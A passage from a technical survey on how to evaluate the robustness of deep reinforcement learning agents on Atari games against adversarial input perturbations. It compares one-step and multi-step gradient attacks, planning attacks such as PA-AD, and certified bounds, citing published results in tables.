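FGSM is the special case with K = 1 and α = ε. For an L2 budget, each step follows the rescaled gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

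FGSM with a random start first changes every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. It then computes one gradient at that noisy frame, takes one step and projects the result. It needs only one gradient, like ordinary FGSM, but repeated attempts can give different perturbations.

Some losses need randomness to get the attack moving. Zhang and colleagues considered a loss that measures how far a PPO agent's perturbed output is from its clean output. At the clean frame this distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero and plain PGD never moves. They suggest adding random noise to each gradient step. The cross-entropy loss against a single preferred action doesn't have this problem.

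Momentum variants keep a running total of past gradients. Inkawhich and colleagues applied one to Atari:

gₖ₊₁ = μ × gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

The attacker starts with g₀ = 0 and uses g in place of the gradient in each step. The factor μ sets how much of the previous g carries over. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives them all the same overall weight, however steep the loss is at that point.

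Suppose a pixel's slopes in three successive steps, after this division, are +0.03, +0.03 and −0.01. Plain PGD brightens the pixel twice and then darkens it. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05, which are all positive, so the attack brightens the pixel three times. Momentum can keep a brief reversal in slope from changing the pixel's direction, but it can carry the pixel past the best value. Inkawhich and colleagues used momentum partly to avoid perturbations that fit only the attacker's substitute network, but as reported earlier, extra steps helped little there.

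### Step size and projection

A common step size is α = ε/K. Zhang and colleagues give it as typical for their attack, *RoAd-RL* uses it by default with K = 10, and several other attacks divide the budget this way. If the attack starts from the clean frame, K steps of ε/K add up to at most ε, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. The projection then only has to keep pixels between 0 and 1.

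The drawback is that a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at all K steps. Each step in the opposite direction cancels an earlier one. With K = 10 and three reversed steps, the pixel moves seven steps one way and three the other, and ends at 0.4ε. With five reversed steps, it ends where it started.

A small final change to a pixel can be correct, as in the example above, where 0.4ε was close to the best value. But a pixel's slope can also reverse early, while other pixels are still far from their final values. If that pixel's best value turns out to be at its limit, the attack has no steps left to move it there.

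Larger steps combined with projection avoid this. Ten steps of ε/4 allow a pixel to travel up to 2.5ε in total, enough to reach a limit and come back. The table shows where a pixel ends after ten steps, seven of them upwards and three downwards:

| Step size | The downward steps come first | The downward steps come last |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 0.4ε | 0.4ε |
| ε/4 | ε | 0.25ε |
| 2ε | ε | −ε |

With steps of ε/10, the order of the gradients makes no difference. With steps of ε/4, later gradients have more influence, which usually helps because the attacker computed them closer to the final frame. With steps of 2ε or more, only the last gradient affects the result, because every step moves the pixel to one of its limits.

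Steps that large can make a ten-step attack worse than no attack. In the curved example, the pixel would jump between 1 and −1 and end at −1, where the loss is 16.5 below its clean value. An attacker can guard against this by keeping the frame with the highest loss so far, instead of the last one.

### Random restarts

PGD increases the loss from its starting point and can stop at a local maximum even when the budget contains a higher one. Suppose the loss for one pixel rises steadily by 1 as η goes from 0 to 1. As η goes from 0 to −1, the loss first falls to 0.5 below its clean value at η = −0.5, then rises to 3 above it at η = −1. The slope at the clean frame is positive, so FGSM and PGD starting there both move to η = 1 and raise the loss by 1, however many steps PGD takes.

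A random start below −0.5 leads to the higher peak instead. One start in four lands there, so ten restarts have a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94 percent chance of finding that peak at least once. The attacker runs the whole attack from each start and keeps the best result. The probability can't be calculated this simply when thousands of pixels change together, but restarts help for the same reason.

After a random start, K steps of size ε/K can be too small to take a pixel to its limit. For example, a pixel that starts at −0.8ε and moves up by ε/10 ten times reaches only 0.2ε, while the upper limit is ε. The steps have to be at least 2ε/K for every pixel to be able to reach either limit. RoAd-RL offers a random start as an option, so a user who switches it on should also consider increasing the step size.

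### SA-DQN under 10 and 50 steps

Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari agents with ten PGD steps at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 and averaged the returns over 50 episodes. They trained two versions of SA-DQN. One uses PGD during training to find perturbed frames on which another action comes close to replacing the preferred one, and penalizes the network for them. The other replaces that search with convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on how much the outputs can change under any allowed perturbation.

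| Agent | Attack | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN | none | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,308 |
| Vanilla DQN | 10 steps | −21.0 | 0.0 | 56 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | none | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,245 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 10 steps | 21.0 | 23.7 | 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | none | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 10 steps | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,232 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 50 steps | 21.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 |

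Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 gradient steps did no further damage to the convex-relaxation agents. In Pong and Freeway, extra steps could not have made a difference, because the researchers proved that no perturbation within the budget would change any action. RoadRunner is a more useful test, since the proof covered fewer than half of the actions there. The agent scored 44,638 without an attack, 44,732 under 10 steps and 44,678 under 50. The differences are much smaller than the standard error of each average, which is about 1,000 points.

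The table has no 50-step results for the SA-DQN agents trained with PGD. Testing those agents with the longer attack mattered more, because they had no proof to support their scores and ten steps already lowered their returns in Freeway and BankHeist. In RoadRunner, ten steps cut the return from 34,032 to 20,402, and more steps might have cut it further.

### Four steps against ten

Zhang and colleagues' table also includes scores from an earlier defence that was tested against only four PGD steps, which they describe as a weaker attack. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) splits the agent into two networks. One learns Q-values from clean frames in the normal way. The other, called the student, learns to copy the first network's preferred action from frames perturbed by a one-step attack. The student then plays the game.

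They attacked the whole four-frame stack with a budget of 0.004, almost exactly 1/255, and averaged the scores over 15 games. An appendix gives the results for 1, 4 and 50 steps:

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1 step | 4 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Vanilla DQN | 20.2 | −21.0 | −20.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong | Student | 16.7 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Freeway | Vanilla DQN | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
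| Freeway | Student | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| Boxing | Vanilla DQN | 95.9 | 7.4 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| Boxing | Student | 93.3 | 62.9 | 70.3 | 66.9 |

In Pong and Freeway, a single step took the vanilla agents to the lowest possible score, so extra steps could not lower it further. The students' scores fell about as much under 1 step as under 50, even though they were trained only on one-step perturbations. This suggests that at 1/255 the loss is close enough to linear for one step to have most of the effect of a longer attack.

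Road Runner may be an exception. The student's average score fell from 11,560 under 1 step to 9,293 under 4 and 7,660 under 50. Fifteen games are too few to tell whether the extra steps caused this decline, because Road Runner scores vary so much that each average has a standard error of around 3,000 points.

The scores that Zhang and colleagues quote come from different students, which Fischer and colleagues had also attacked during training. That attack reverses the sign of the step, so it reinforces the agent's current choice and makes the training seem more successful than it is. In Pong, these students scored 18.1 under 4-step attacks and 18.7 under 50-step attacks. The difference between 4 and 10 steps is therefore unlikely to have distorted the comparison with SA-DQN much. The different inputs and the shorter training (4 million frames instead of 6 million) probably mattered more.

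The number of steps did matter for the DQNs that Fischer and colleagues attacked during training. In Pong, these agents' average score fell from 20.5 without an attack to −5.8 under a 1-step attack, −12.9 under 4 steps and −13.7 under 50. Most of the further drop came between 1 and 4 steps. The training attack seems to have made the agents partly robust by accident, so a single step no longer reduced them to the minimum score.

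### An agent that passes one test and fails the other

The clearest evidence that the number of steps can reverse a verdict comes from larger budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, trained DQN agents on frames perturbed by random-start FGSM and tested each one with four attacks:

- 30-step PGD.
- Random-start FGSM, with one start and one step.
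- A "multi" version of random-start FGSM, which tries up to 1,000 starts and uses the first perturbation that changes the victim's action.
- A "multi-targeted" version, which tries all 1,000 starts and uses the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value.

These are the Pong results for three agents, averaged over 20 episodes. All three scored between 20.8 and 21.0 without an attack. The last one comes from a curriculum based on RADIAL, which trains with calculated output ranges instead of perturbed frames:

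| Agent | Test budget | Random-start FGSM | 30-step PGD | Multi | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 10/255 | 10/255 | 20.1 | −16.7 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Trained at 25/255 | 25/255 | 19.6 | −21.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| RADIAL curriculum | 20/255 | 12.3 | 21.0 | −20.9 | −20.7 |
| RADIAL curriculum | 25/255 | −20.7 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The return of the agent trained at 10/255 drops by 2 percent under random-start FGSM and by 90 percent under PGD. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would have concluded that the agent was almost perfectly robust. More random starts would hardly have changed that conclusion, since the targeted version of the attack computed 1,000 gradients per frame and lowered the score only to 18.1. PGD caused the larger drop with 30 gradients per frame because it computed each one at the perturbed frame produced by the previous step.

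The RADIAL-curriculum agent, by contrast, lost no points under PGD at 25/255 but lost almost every point under a single step from a random start. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the gradients of their RADIAL-curriculum agents in Pong were close to zero almost everywhere. This can happen when many of the network's units are inactive on ordinary frames. If the gradient is exactly zero at the clean frame, PGD cannot find a direction in which to change it, however many steps it takes. Random noise can change the frame enough to activate some of those units.

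The step size may also have weakened PGD. Wu and Vorobeychik used 0.1, apparently on the 0–1 pixel scale. A budget of 10/255 lets each pixel move 0.039 in either direction, so a single step was larger than the whole 0.078 range. At that budget, each step pushed nearly every pixel to one of its limits. The attack still defeated the first agent, but smaller steps might have done more damage to other agents.

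Wu and Vorobeychik report the lowest average return across the four attacks. This is sensible because an attacker can use whichever one works best. They observed that PGD was usually the strongest on agents with useful gradients, while the targeted version was often the strongest on agents without them.

### Why one-step training can fail

Training an agent on one-step perturbations is meant to make it less sensitive to all perturbations within the budget. But its training loss can also fall because the loss becomes so curved that a single step overshoots the harmful perturbations and lands on a harmless one. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, because training uses only the perturbations that the single step produces.

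The single-pixel example shows the second case. FGSM moves the pixel to η = 1, which makes the victim more confident in its original action. That frame would give training no error to correct, even though a smaller change, to η = 0.325, would make the victim less confident.

Wu and Vorobeychik's results for BankHeist show the same kind of failure in a trained agent. They trained this agent at 15/255, and it scored 1,295.5 without an attack:

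| Test budget | Random-start FGSM | 30-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 228.5 | 12.5 |
| 10/255 | 371.5 | 0.0 |
| 15/255 | 422.5 | 0.0 |

The agent's return under the one-step attack almost doubled when the budget rose from 5/255 to 15/255, although an effective attack should do at least as much damage at the larger budget. The agent resists the one-step attack best at the budget used in training, but 30-step PGD reduces its return to zero at that same budget.

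The same problem disrupted training in FruitBot, a game with computer-generated levels that Wu and Vorobeychik used to test PPO agents. At some point random-start FGSM stopped hurting the agent even at the target budget, although 30-step PGD still did. They then ended the training, because the perturbations had become uninformative and further training made the agent less robust. In Jumper, another such game, random-start FGSM was too weak to use for training at all, so they used ten-step PGD.

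### A curriculum that held up in Pong

One-step training sometimes works. Wu and Vorobeychik's main proposal is to increase the budget gradually. They start from a RADIAL agent that already withstands 3/255 and train it on random-start FGSM perturbations at 4/255, then 5/255, and so on. In Pong, they train up to three copies at each budget and continue with the best one, judged by its returns with and without an attack. A faster version skips budgets the agent already withstands and needed over 70 percent fewer training phases in Pong.

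Their training attack favors actions with low Q-values, whereas the usual one just makes the preferred action less likely. A separate copy of the network computes those Q-values from the clean frame, so the perturbation can't distort them.

The table gives the lowest average Pong score under any of the four attacks. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest of three training runs:

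| Agent | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Trained only at 25/255 | −16.9 to 18.0 | −20.8 to −0.8 | −21.0 to −19.4 |
| Curriculum, every budget | 20.8 to 21.0 | 20.5 to 21.0 | 20.1 to 21.0 |
| Curriculum with skipping | 21.0 | 20.7 to 21.0 | 20.8 to 20.9 |

The curriculum agents kept nearly perfect scores at 25/255 under both 30 steps and 1,000 random starts, so their robustness extended beyond the one-step attack used in training. This may be because the budget grows by only one gray level at a time, so the agent is already robust to most of the allowed perturbations when each phase begins.

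The same method was less successful in other games, where two curriculum agents looked highly robust under a one-step attack but lost much of their score under PGD. The BankHeist agent scored 1,295 without an attack, 1,175 under random-start FGSM at 15/255 and 249 under 30-step PGD. The Freeway agent scored 34.0 without an attack, 33.0 under the one-step attack at 20/255 and 17.4 under PGD.

### When extra steps are worth the cost

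One gradient step is often enough to test a vanilla agent, because FGSM already reduces many of them to the lowest possible score. If a vanilla agent withstands one step, as some do at very small budgets, the evaluator should try more steps.

A one-step result is weak evidence of how a robustly trained agent would do against a longer attack, especially at budgets well above 1/255 or if the agent was trained on one-step perturbations. Testing with 1, 10 and 50 steps shows whether the return is still falling. Random starts also help, because a return that stays high at every step count could also mean that the gradient is zero at the clean frame. For the result to be reproducible, the evaluator has to report the number of steps K, the step size, the kind of start and the number of restarts.

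Few recent Atari papers seem to vary the number of gradient steps. RoAd-RL, from 2026, lets the user set it, but its experiments use a lunar lander and a driving simulator. Those agents receive 8 and 25 numbers at each time step instead of thousands of pixels, so the results may not carry over to Atari.

The main cost of an attack is the number of gradients per frame. Each one takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the slopes. FGSM needs one gradient, K-step PGD needs K, and PGD with R starts needs R × K. The table assumes 20 episodes of 2,000 decisions each, and 1.3 milliseconds per gradient, the time that Tekgul and colleagues measured for FGSM on a Pong agent:

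| Attack | Gradients per frame | Time for 40,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with or without a random start | 1 | 52 seconds |
| 10-step PGD | 10 | 9 minutes |
| 30-step PGD | 30 | 26 minutes |
| 50-step PGD | 50 | 43 minutes |
| 10-step PGD with 20 starts | 200 | 2.9 hours |
| 1,000 random starts, one step each | 1,000 | 14 hours |

The times in the table are based on computing gradients one at a time. A graphics processor can handle many random starts at once, so restarts take much less time than the table shows. But the steps of a single PGD run must happen in order, because each gradient depends on the frame that the previous step produced. An attacker who wants only to change the action can stop as soon as it changes, which avoids most of the later steps against a fragile agent.

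Even 50-step PGD is fast enough for testing a finished agent, but computing time is a bigger obstacle in training, where millions of frames need perturbations. Wu and Vorobeychik report that a training run took 10 hours for FruitBot with random-start FGSM and 34 hours for Jumper with ten-step PGD, on the same type of graphics card. To save time, they used one-step perturbations for their Atari agents and stored each perturbation with its frame for reuse. An evaluator can test an agent with many more steps than were practical for its developers in training.

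## Testing whether a stronger attack fits within the same budget

An attack can prove that an agent is fragile, but not that it is robust. If a Pong agent still scores 20 under PGD, perhaps no allowed perturbation can hurt it much, or perhaps PGD failed to find the harmful ones. An evaluator therefore has to look for stronger attacks within the same budget before trusting a small drop in return.

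### Limits from above and below

Let W be the lowest average return that any attack within the budget could force. Every attack gives an upper limit on W, and a proof about the network can sometimes give a lower one:

proven lower bound ≤ W ≤ return under any attack

A return of −21 in Pong settles the question, because no score is lower. A return of 20 only places W somewhere between −21 and 20. An evaluator can narrow the range with a series of checks:

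1. Add random noise of the same size, to see whether the attack beats it.
2. Give the attack more gradient steps and random restarts.
3. Run several attacks that pursue different aims, and report the lowest return.
4. Train an attacker on the game score.
5. Compute a bound from below.

### Noise, steps and restarts

The random noise used for comparison should be as large as the attack's perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget ε, so the noise should move each pixel by ε too, up or down at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has an L2 norm only 58 percent as large.

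If a computed attack does less damage than noise, it isn't working. Sun and colleagues tested a RADIAL-DQN agent on RoadRunner that scored 39,102 without an attack. At a budget of 3/255, noise lowered its return to 23,766, but a gradient attack targeting the action with the lowest Q-value left it at 39,866. This is probably because the attack targets only one action per frame, and when it can't make the agent choose that action, the agent often keeps its original choice.

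The next test is to add more steps and restarts, which Wu and Vorobeychik found can turn a near-perfect score into a near-total loss. These only improve the search for a given objective, so an attack that targets a harmless action will just produce that action more reliably.

### Several attacks, one lowest return

Three aims are common in attacks on Atari agents. Sun and colleagues call them MinBest, MinQ and MaxDiff:

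- MinBest makes the victim's preferred action less likely, as Huang and colleagues did.
- MinQ steers the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value.
- MaxDiff moves the action probabilities as far as possible from their clean values.

None of these attacks is always the strongest. Against a vanilla DQN in RoadRunner, MinQ was stronger than MinBest, with the agent's return at 5,765 under MinQ and 17,012 under MinBest. In Pong, MinBest was stronger, with a return of −10 compared with 14 under MinQ. MinQ targets a more harmful action, but MinBest can use whichever action is easiest to reach.

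Even when two attacks have nearly the same aim, which one lowers the return more can depend on the game. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports returns under both PGD and MinBest at a budget of 1/255. The SA-DQN agent trained with PGD scored lower under PGD in BankHeist (966, compared with 1,118 under MinBest) but lower under MinBest in Freeway (21.1, compared with 23.4 under PGD).

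The evaluator should report the lowest return, because an agent can get a high average by surviving weak attacks. Sun and colleagues tested A2C agents on BankHeist with noise and four attacks at 1/255. A vanilla agent averaged 972 across the five tests and an agent trained on MinBest perturbations averaged 888, but their lowest returns were 436 and 704, respectively. Ranking them by average therefore places the more fragile agent first.

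However, the lowest of many averages is low partly by luck. If 20 equally strong attacks each have a standard error of 1,000 points, the lowest of their averages will typically be about 1,900 points too low. Running the attack with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this bias.

### Why attacking frame by frame is short-sighted

PGD and the three attacks above compute the perturbation for each frame separately. They change the current action but don't account for where the new action leads, or what the attacker could do there.

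Suppose an agent reaches a fork. One road is safe and worth 5 points. The other leads to a bridge, where the agent can cross for 10 points or jump off for none. Without an attack, it crosses the bridge and scores 10. Assume the attacker can change either decision.

MinBest changes the agent's preferred action at the fork, which sends it down the safe road for 5 points. MinQ does the same, because the safe road has a lower Q-value (5) than the bridge (10). The bridge's Q-value is correct only if nobody interferes there. A planning attacker lets the agent choose the bridge and then makes it jump off, for a score of 0.

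Sun and colleagues use a decision problem of the same shape to prove that MinBest can miss the strongest attack, and they prove similar results for the other two aims. Zhang and colleagues had already shown what the strongest attack must satisfy. For a victim that always takes its top action in a game without randomness, and leaving out discounting, their equation becomes:

W(s) = the minimum, over all actions a the attacker can induce in state s, of r(s, a) + W(s′)

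Here r is the score the action earns and s′ is the state it leads to. W is the smaller of 10 and 0 on the bridge, and the smaller of 5 and 0 at the fork, so the bridge is the worse road for an agent under attack. Because W(s) depends on W at the next state, finding the strongest attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem, whose environment is the victim and the game together.

### PA-AD, an attack that plans

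One way to solve this problem is to train a network that takes in the true frames and outputs the perturbed ones, an approach Sun and colleagues call SA-RL. On Atari the network has to output 28,224 numbers at every decision, which makes learning very slow. In their tests SA-RL did about as little damage as noise, and the attacked DQN scored 20 in Pong and 43,615 in RoadRunner.

Their own attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the work between a director and an actor. The director is a trained network that chooses what the victim should do, and the actor is a gradient attack that finds the perturbation. Against a DQN, each training step works as follows:

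1. The director receives the true frame stack and picks an action for the victim.
2. The actor computes a perturbation within the budget that pushes this action's output above all the others.
3. The victim acts on the perturbed stack, and the game continues.
4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and learns from it.

In Pong, the director chooses among six actions instead of setting 28,224 pixel values. It also learns which actions the actor can reach, because choosing an unreachable one doesn't lower the score.

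Victims that sample their actions need a different signal. The director gives each action a number between −1 and 1, and the numbers add up to 0. A positive number means the action should become more likely. The actor then shifts the victim's probabilities as far as it can in the direction given by these numbers.

Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director with a perfect actor finds the strongest attack within the budget. In practice, the director may stop learning too early and the actor only approximates the best perturbation, so the return under PA-AD is only an upper limit on W. They also tested PA-AD on MountainCar, a small control task with a known minimum score of −200. PA-AD lowered a DQN's score to −199.45, while SA-RL reached only −128 with the same amount of training.

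PA-AD needs much more preparation than PGD. The researchers trained the director for 5 million frames against each DQN, almost as many as the 6 million they used to train the DQN. Once the director is trained, the attack runs quickly, since the actor takes a single FGSM step against vanilla agents.

### Thirteen tests on vanilla agents

Sun and colleagues tested seven DQN and six A2C agents, all with four stacked frames, and averaged each return over 1,000 episodes. The budgets are L-infinity limits on the 0–1 scale. "Best other attack" is the lowest return under MinBest, MinBest with momentum, MinQ (for DQN only), MaxDiff or SA-RL:

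| Victim and game | Budget | No attack | Noise | MinBest | Best other attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | −21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 775 | 256 |
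| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 26 | 0 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 19 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −11 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 74 | 44 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 940 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 | 134 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 5,410 | 2,773 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 46 | 4 |

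PA-AD has the lowest return in every row. An evaluator who ran only MinBest against the DQN in RoadRunner would have reported a 63 percent drop in return, although PA-AD causes a 100 percent drop within the same budget.

PA-AD's advantage is smaller against the best of the attacks that need less computation. The DQN's score in Seaquest is 33 points lower under PA-AD, which is within the standard error of the difference. In Freeway and in Pong with A2C, the advantage is only two or three points. The table also doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from planning, because PA-AD's actor also uses a different loss from MinBest.

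The tiny budgets help make the differences visible. Eleven of the thirteen budgets are below 1/510, so rounding to 8 bits would erase the perturbations. Those results therefore measure only how sensitive the networks are.

At larger budgets, planning may matter less against a vanilla agent because the attacker can control it almost completely. Sun and colleagues picked random target actions for a Pong DQN and ran 100-step PGD with a budget of 0.005. The attack induced the target action every time, compared with 15 percent of the time for an image classifier with a similar network. If an attacker can induce any action in any state, W is the worst score possible in the game.

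### PA-AD against robustly trained agents

Robustly trained agents are a more useful test, because the attacker can change only some of their actions and has to use those opportunities well. Sun and colleagues attacked published SA-DQN and RADIAL agents with 30-step PGD inside every attack, including PA-AD, and averaged over 50 episodes:

| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
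| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,824 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 801 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,198 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 644 | 620 |

The two RADIAL agents are almost equally robust in RoadRunner at a budget of 1/255, but at 3/255 PA-AD reduces RADIAL-DQN's return by 97 percent and RADIAL-A3C's by only 4 percent. RADIAL-A3C's small loss under PA-AD is better evidence of robustness than a small loss under PGD alone, though another attack could still reduce its return further.

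The later figures for RADIAL-DQN don't match those of Oikarinen and colleagues, who reported a RoadRunner return of 39,560 under ten-step PGD at 3/255. In the later tests, noise alone lowered the return to 23,766, so extra gradient steps can't fully explain the difference. The two groups may have tested different versions of the agent.

An agent trained against a short-sighted attack can look more robust than it is when tested with the same attack. In BankHeist, the A2C agent trained on MinBest perturbations scored 948 without an attack. At a budget of 1/255, it lost 2 percent of its return under MinBest but 26 percent under PA-AD. An agent that Sun and colleagues trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker lost less under PA-AD, dropping 20 percent from 1,076 to 862.

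Defences that change how the agent processes its input may also need attacks built for them. *Breaking the Barrier* used strengthened versions of PGD and PA-AD against agents that add noise to their input and take a vote.

### Tuning the learned attacker

A learned attacker can fail because of poor training settings, which makes the victim look robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against agents controlling simulated robots. The agents had six different defences, and the paper lists the strongest 5 percent of combinations for each. The lists had little in common, so settings that work well against one agent may fail against another.

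Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers of three kinds, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. The agent with the best average return across attackers still failed badly against some of them. They recommend reporting the lowest return or, when rare failures matter less, the average return against the most damaging few percent of attackers. The attacks on all six defences took about 8,300 processor hours per environment.

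No comparable search seems to exist for Atari, where the networks are larger and every input is an image. A less demanding safeguard is to tune the attacker separately for each victim, give every victim the same number of tries, and publish the settings tried.

### The share of actions that no attack can change

Proofs give lower bounds on W. They start with an interval for each of the network's outputs that contains every value the output can take under an allowed perturbation. A simple method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. If one input is between 0.4 and 0.5 and another is between 0.2 and 0.3, twice the first minus three times the second must lie between −0.1 and 0.4.

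The intervals are usually too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for how values depend on each other. If two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.1 to 0.1. These errors grow from layer to layer. Convex relaxation accounts for some of the dependencies and can give narrower intervals.

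An action is certified if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of every other action's interval. No attack within the budget can then change it. The action certification rate, which Zhang and colleagues report for their Atari agents, is the share of actions during play that are certified.

A rate of 100 percent guarantees the return on the tested episodes, because the agent takes the same first action with or without an attack, so it reaches the same second state, takes the same action there, and so on to the end. New episodes may contain frames that the evaluator hasn't checked.

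A certification rate below 100 percent is weak evidence about the return. In a game of 2,000 decisions, a rate of 98 percent leaves 40 actions that an attacker might be able to change, and one early change can lead to frames that never appeared in the original episode. An agent with a rate of 0 can still play well under attack. The SA-DQN agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD had no certified actions in Pong, yet it scored 21 under ten-step PGD.

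An agent can also have a high rate and still play poorly. In Freeway, Oikarinen and colleagues tried an alternative RADIAL loss that gave a rate of 100 percent and a return of 21.75, while their main version had a rate of 99.8 percent and a return of 33.2.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted a measure in points, so they used the output intervals to play out a bad game. Their Greedy Worst-Case Reward works like this for a DQN:

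1. For the current frame, compute the interval for each action's Q-value.
2. Find the largest of the lower ends. Every action whose upper end reaches this value counts as possible.
3. Take the possible action with the lowest Q-value on the clean frame.
4. Add the reward and repeat until the episode ends.

For A3C, the procedure uses action probabilities instead of Q-values. It computes no perturbation and assumes that an attacker could induce any action.

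Suppose three actions have clean Q-values of 2.0, 1.7 and 0.5. If each interval extends 0.4 in both directions, the largest lower end is 1.6 and the upper ends are 2.4, 2.1 and 0.9. Only the first two actions are possible, because their upper ends exceed 1.6, and the procedure takes the second. If a cruder method gives intervals that extend 1.0 in both directions, the largest lower end falls to 1.0 and the third action's upper end rises to 1.5. The procedure then takes the third action, although the network is the same.

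The measure can be lower than W because it counts as possible some actions that an attacker can't cause. It can also be higher than W because the choice in step 3 is as short-sighted as MinQ. At the fork in the earlier example, step 3 would select the safe road, and the measure would be 5 points instead of 0.

Trying every sequence of possible actions would remove the second error and give a true lower bound on the agent's reward when the game and the agent are both deterministic. Oikarinen and colleagues call this bound the Absolute Worst-Case Reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 80 steps give 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴.

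They compared the two measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, checking whether a RADIAL-DQN agent would always score its first point. The greedy measure matched the exhaustive search in every episode at three of the five perturbation sizes. At the other two, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and was too optimistic in 3. This is encouraging, but the test covers a short stretch of a simple game and an agent with very few uncertain actions. The greedy choice has more chances to go wrong in a long game against a less robust agent.

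### Reading a gap between attack and bound

The table compares PGD, the greedy measure and the certification rate at 1/255, from 20 runs per result by Oikarinen and colleagues:

| Agent and game | No attack | PGD | Greedy measure | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DQN, Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 | 0% |
| Vanilla A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| RADIAL-A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 76% |
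| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60% |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99% |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 1,037 | 975 | 852 | 72% |

For the vanilla A3C agent in Pong, the PGD result and the greedy measure are as far apart as the game allows. PGD may have missed a much more damaging attack, or the intervals may be so wide that every action counts as possible. In the second case, the greedy measure only shows how badly the agent plays when it keeps taking its least preferred action. The gap therefore doesn't establish whether the agent is robust or fragile.

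Some indirect evidence suggests that the A3C agent is vulnerable. Sun and colleagues attacked an A2C agent, trained with a closely related method, and its score in Pong fell to −13 at a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of 1/255. However, that agent takes four frames as input and has no max-pooling layers, so the result may not carry over to the A3C agent. Training a PA-AD attacker against the A3C agent would be a more direct test.

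SA-DQN in RoadRunner has a similarly large gap, but PA-AD, a planning attack, left an SA-DQN agent with 38,652 points at the same budget. That makes a worst case of 0 less likely but doesn't rule it out. Narrower intervals would also help by raising the lower bound.

The greedy measure isn't a proven lower bound, so a small gap is also weaker evidence than it looks. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's greedy result is higher than its return without an attack, though the difference is within the uncertainty of the averages.

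Zhang and colleagues thought most reinforcement learning tasks were too complex for a guaranteed return. The following year, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *CROP* (2021) obtained such guarantees for agents that add random noise to their observations. The noise partly hides a small perturbation, which limits how far an attack can shift the distribution of scores over many noisy games. In a one-point version of Pong, undefended agents scored lower under an actual attack than the minimum guaranteed for agents that added noise.

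These guarantees cover the average score of the noisy agent, and more noise can lower that score even without an attack. The guarantees also depend on how the attacker behaves. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that CROP certifies each step against an attacker who doesn't adapt during the game. The paper also proves tighter bounds, especially in Freeway.

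## Counting attacked frames and budgets for a whole episode

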